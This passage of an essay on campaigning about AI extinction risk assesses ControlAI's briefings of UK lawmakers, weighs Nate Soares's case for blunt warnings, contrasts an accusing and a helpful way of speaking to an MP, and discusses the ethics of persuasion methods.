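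lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster and the others in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of those who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. Others signed without a meeting, so dividing the supporters by the number of briefings would exaggerate the success rate. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they say so at the start.

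The staffers were wrong to think that no lawmaker would sign, but it is much less clear that the briefings changed anyone's mind about the danger. Nobody asked the lawmakers before and after the meeting how likely they thought extinction was. The statement's first sentence only reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker could truthfully sign it while doubting that AI will kill anyone. Those who spent 45 minutes on the subject were also probably more open to it than those who ignored the emails.

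García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes also spread during those months and AI made visible progress. She adds that members found it easier to sign once 40 or 50 colleagues had, and that supporters then introduced her to others. The success rate may have risen because the briefings improved, the news got worse, or members followed their colleagues.

lgonza's assessment compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three people briefing politicians, while a campaign for a climate and nature bill gained about 45 a year. This suggests that ControlAI worked quickly. But the campaigns asked for different things at different times, so they can't stand in for a group of similar lawmakers who heard nothing from ControlAI, or who heard a milder warning. The assessment acknowledges that some of the supporters might have reached similar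 views anyway.

ControlAI could find out more without much extra work. Of the next 160 lawmakers who accept a meeting, it could brief a random half straight away and the other half three months later. It could send all of them the same short survey just before the second group's meetings. By the usual calculation, 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in the share who consider extinction a serious possibility. ControlAI could also choose at random whether each briefing opens with extinction or cyberattacks.

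The campaign has had effects beyond the signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and in March a group of MPs proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, but that bills of this type very rarely become law.

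### The case against softening it

Nate Soares thinks many people who fear AI are far too careful when they talk about it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay published by MIRI, the institute he runs, he argues that listeners discount a warning when the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and that people often misjudge what a listener is ready to hear.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared. Even the boldest guest softened the message, suggesting only that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and said this could start within three years.

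Soares also thinks that softened warnings arouse suspicion. He describes California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, as more or less asking companies to file annual safety reports. In his account, politicians doubted that anyone who believed everyone was about to die would ask for an annual report, so they concluded that the bill was really about something else, such as protecting big companies from competition. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he adds that speakers who talk about a lesser danger use up their chance to talk about the main one. They may also fall out with people who share their main fear but dislike the rules they propose for the lesser danger. He suspects that speakers often mistake their own discomfort for evidence that the listener would react badly.

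Soares's evidence, which he reports himself, is mixed. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky sent their book, which doesn't soften anything, to people who might endorse it. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, although some of the officials praised the book privately. The endorsements show that some serious people respond well to a blunt warning, while the private praise suggests that agreeing with it in public still carried risks.

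The failure of SB 1047 doesn't settle the question either. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill disagreed with him and thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that they each took the failure as confirmation of what they already believed. The signatures ControlAI collected are better evidence for his view, because over a hundred politicians publicly supported a statement that included the word "extinction". But García Martínez won their support by showing them other people's warnings before giving her own explanation. Hobbhahn had found that academics took him less seriously when he opened with extinction.

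A commenter on the essay objected that if a speaker acts as though her belief is obvious and the listener doesn't find it obvious, he may wonder whether she thinks he is an idiot. He also loses an easy opportunity to say, "Actually, why do you think that?" Soares largely accepted the objection and answered that he did not want anyone to pretend that something was obvious, or to be condescending about it.

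Soares explains in a footnote that "cowardice" refers to the content of what people say, not their tone. This removes most of the conflict with the gentler methods. For example, someone can say "I think this is the most likely way for both of us to die, and I'd like to know what you make of that", which is blunt about the danger but friendly to the listener. Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of courage mostly begin with "I", which tells the listener what the speaker believes without insisting that the listener agree.

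The receptive recipe encourages hedging, while Soares distrusts it. A speaker can reconcile the two by hedging only where she is unsure. If she thinks disaster is more likely than not but has no idea when it will come, she can be definite about the danger while admitting that she doesn't know the date. Soares also suggests asking a dismissive listener what he thinks he knows that the Nobel laureates don't, which is less gentle than it needs to be. A listener who has a reason for his doubt will hear this as an order to defer to his betters. Asking "What makes you doubt it?" would bring out the reason.

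### One conversation, written twice

Suppose a woman visits her MP, who opened a data centre in the constituency in March. She says:

"You opened that data centre in March, but I've searched Hansard and you haven't said one word about AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so you can't say nobody told you. Their companies are trying to build machines cleverer than any of us, and nobody knows how to keep them under control. I think those machines would probably kill everyone, including you and me."

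The MP answers that the data centre will bring 200 jobs, and that the company heads are talking up their product. She replies:

"That's what people say when they can't face it. Geoffrey Hinton signed too, and he'd left Google so he could speak freely. You could table a written question asking what ministers would do if a company lost control of an AI system. What's your excuse for not doing it?"

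She could instead begin by asking him what he makes of AI. He gives the same answer, about the 200 jobs and the company heads talking up their product, and she says:

"Those jobs matter, and the company heads do profit if we think their product is powerful. But when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, Geoffrey Hinton signed it too, and he'd left Google so that he could speak freely. These companies are trying to build machines cleverer than any of us, and nobody knows how to keep such machines under control. I think those machines would probably kill everyone, including you and me. You opened that data centre in March, but I found nothing from you about AI in Hansard, so I don't know where you stand. Would you table a written question asking what ministers would do if a company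 lost control of an AI system? If not, I'd like to know what would make you worry more."

She makes the same claims about AI and about the MP's record both times. She has added only her agreement with points he made himself.

| Accusing version | Helpful version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| She opens with his record. | She asks what he thinks and waits for the answer. | She learns what he doubts before choosing her evidence. |
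| "Don't pretend nobody told you." | She leaves this out. | It called him dishonest and gave no information about AI. |
| "That's what people say when they can't face it." | "The company heads do profit if we think their product is powerful." | His doubt is a reasonable one. Hinton's departure from Google now answers it. |
| "You haven't said one word about AI." | "I've searched Hansard and found nothing from you about AI, so I don't know where you stand." | Her search showed that he had been silent. It didn't show why. |
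| "What's your excuse for not doing it?" | "Would you do that? If not, I'd like to know what would make you worry more." | He can refuse without admitting guilt, and his refusal will tell her something. |
| "I think those machines would probably kill everyone, including you and me." | She says the same words. | This is why she came. |

Nobody has tested these two versions against each other. The accusing one might work better on some politicians, who pay attention to angry voters because they turn out at elections. But this MP would be responding to her anger, and could satisfy it with a sympathetic letter. The helpful version gives him more reason to think about AI.

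### Methods that would work just as well for a lie

An ethical objection to nearly all of these methods is that someone who believed a falsehood could also listen patiently, tell a moving story and ask what would change your mind. In 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander called such methods "symmetric weapons" because they serve both sides equally. He preferred evidence and logical debate, which should help the side that is right. Deep canvassing makes the objection look serious, because arguments about immigration had no detectable effect on voters while stories did, even though a story about someone's kindness is weak evidence of whether a policy is wise.

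Taken strictly, the objection would forbid too much, because speaking clearly and turning up on time also help liars. It makes more sense to judge a method by its effect on the listener's judgement. Leaving out an insult removes a distraction from the evidence, which the MP can then weigh and reject. A method that gets him to agree without weighing the evidence bypasses his judgement, even if what he agrees to is true.

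Motivational interviewing can fall on either side of this line. A therapist who repeats back a drinker's reasons to stop and ignores his reasons to continue is steering him, but the drinker came for help with drinking. A friend who mentions AI over lunch hasn't asked for help, and if a speaker echoed only the friend's worries and ignored their doubts, the friend could end up more frightened without having learned anything. Miller and Rollnick themselves caution practitioners against steering people towards an outcome in which the practitioner has a personal stake, and campaigners nearly always have one.

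ControlAI's list of supporters raises a similar problem. Hinton's signature is some evidence about AI, because he knows the subject well. An MP's signature is much weaker evidence, and if many members sign because their colleagues did, a hundred names may represent only a few dozen independent judgements. ControlAI can truthfully tell a nervous member that signing is no longer unusual, but it shouldn't suggest that the number of politicians on the list makes the danger more likely.

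A speaker can check herself by imagining that the listener finds out exactly what she was doing. She could easily admit to asking for the listener's opinion first so that she could answer their actual objection, but not to asking about their children because frightened parents sign things.

Three limits would rule out most of the abuses. First, the speaker should say nothing untrue, whether encouraging or alarming. The 2023 statement, for example, called reducing the risk of extinction a priority but did not say that extinction was likely. Honesty is also practical, according to García Martínez, because politicians compare notes and will notice if a campaigner tells each party something different.

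The speaker should also include the uncomfortable claim. She may start with jobs or deepfakes if she cares about them, but if she expects AI to kill everyone and her listener leaves thinking she is mainly worried about deepfakes, she has misled him. He should be able to tell his wife what the speaker believes and how likely the speaker thinks it is.

Finally, she should leave him free to disagree. This means accepting "no" and "not now", giving him time before he signs anything, and telling him the best argument against her view if he hasn't heard it. If the MP decides not to table the question, she can ask whether she may write to him again when there is new evidence, and wait until then.
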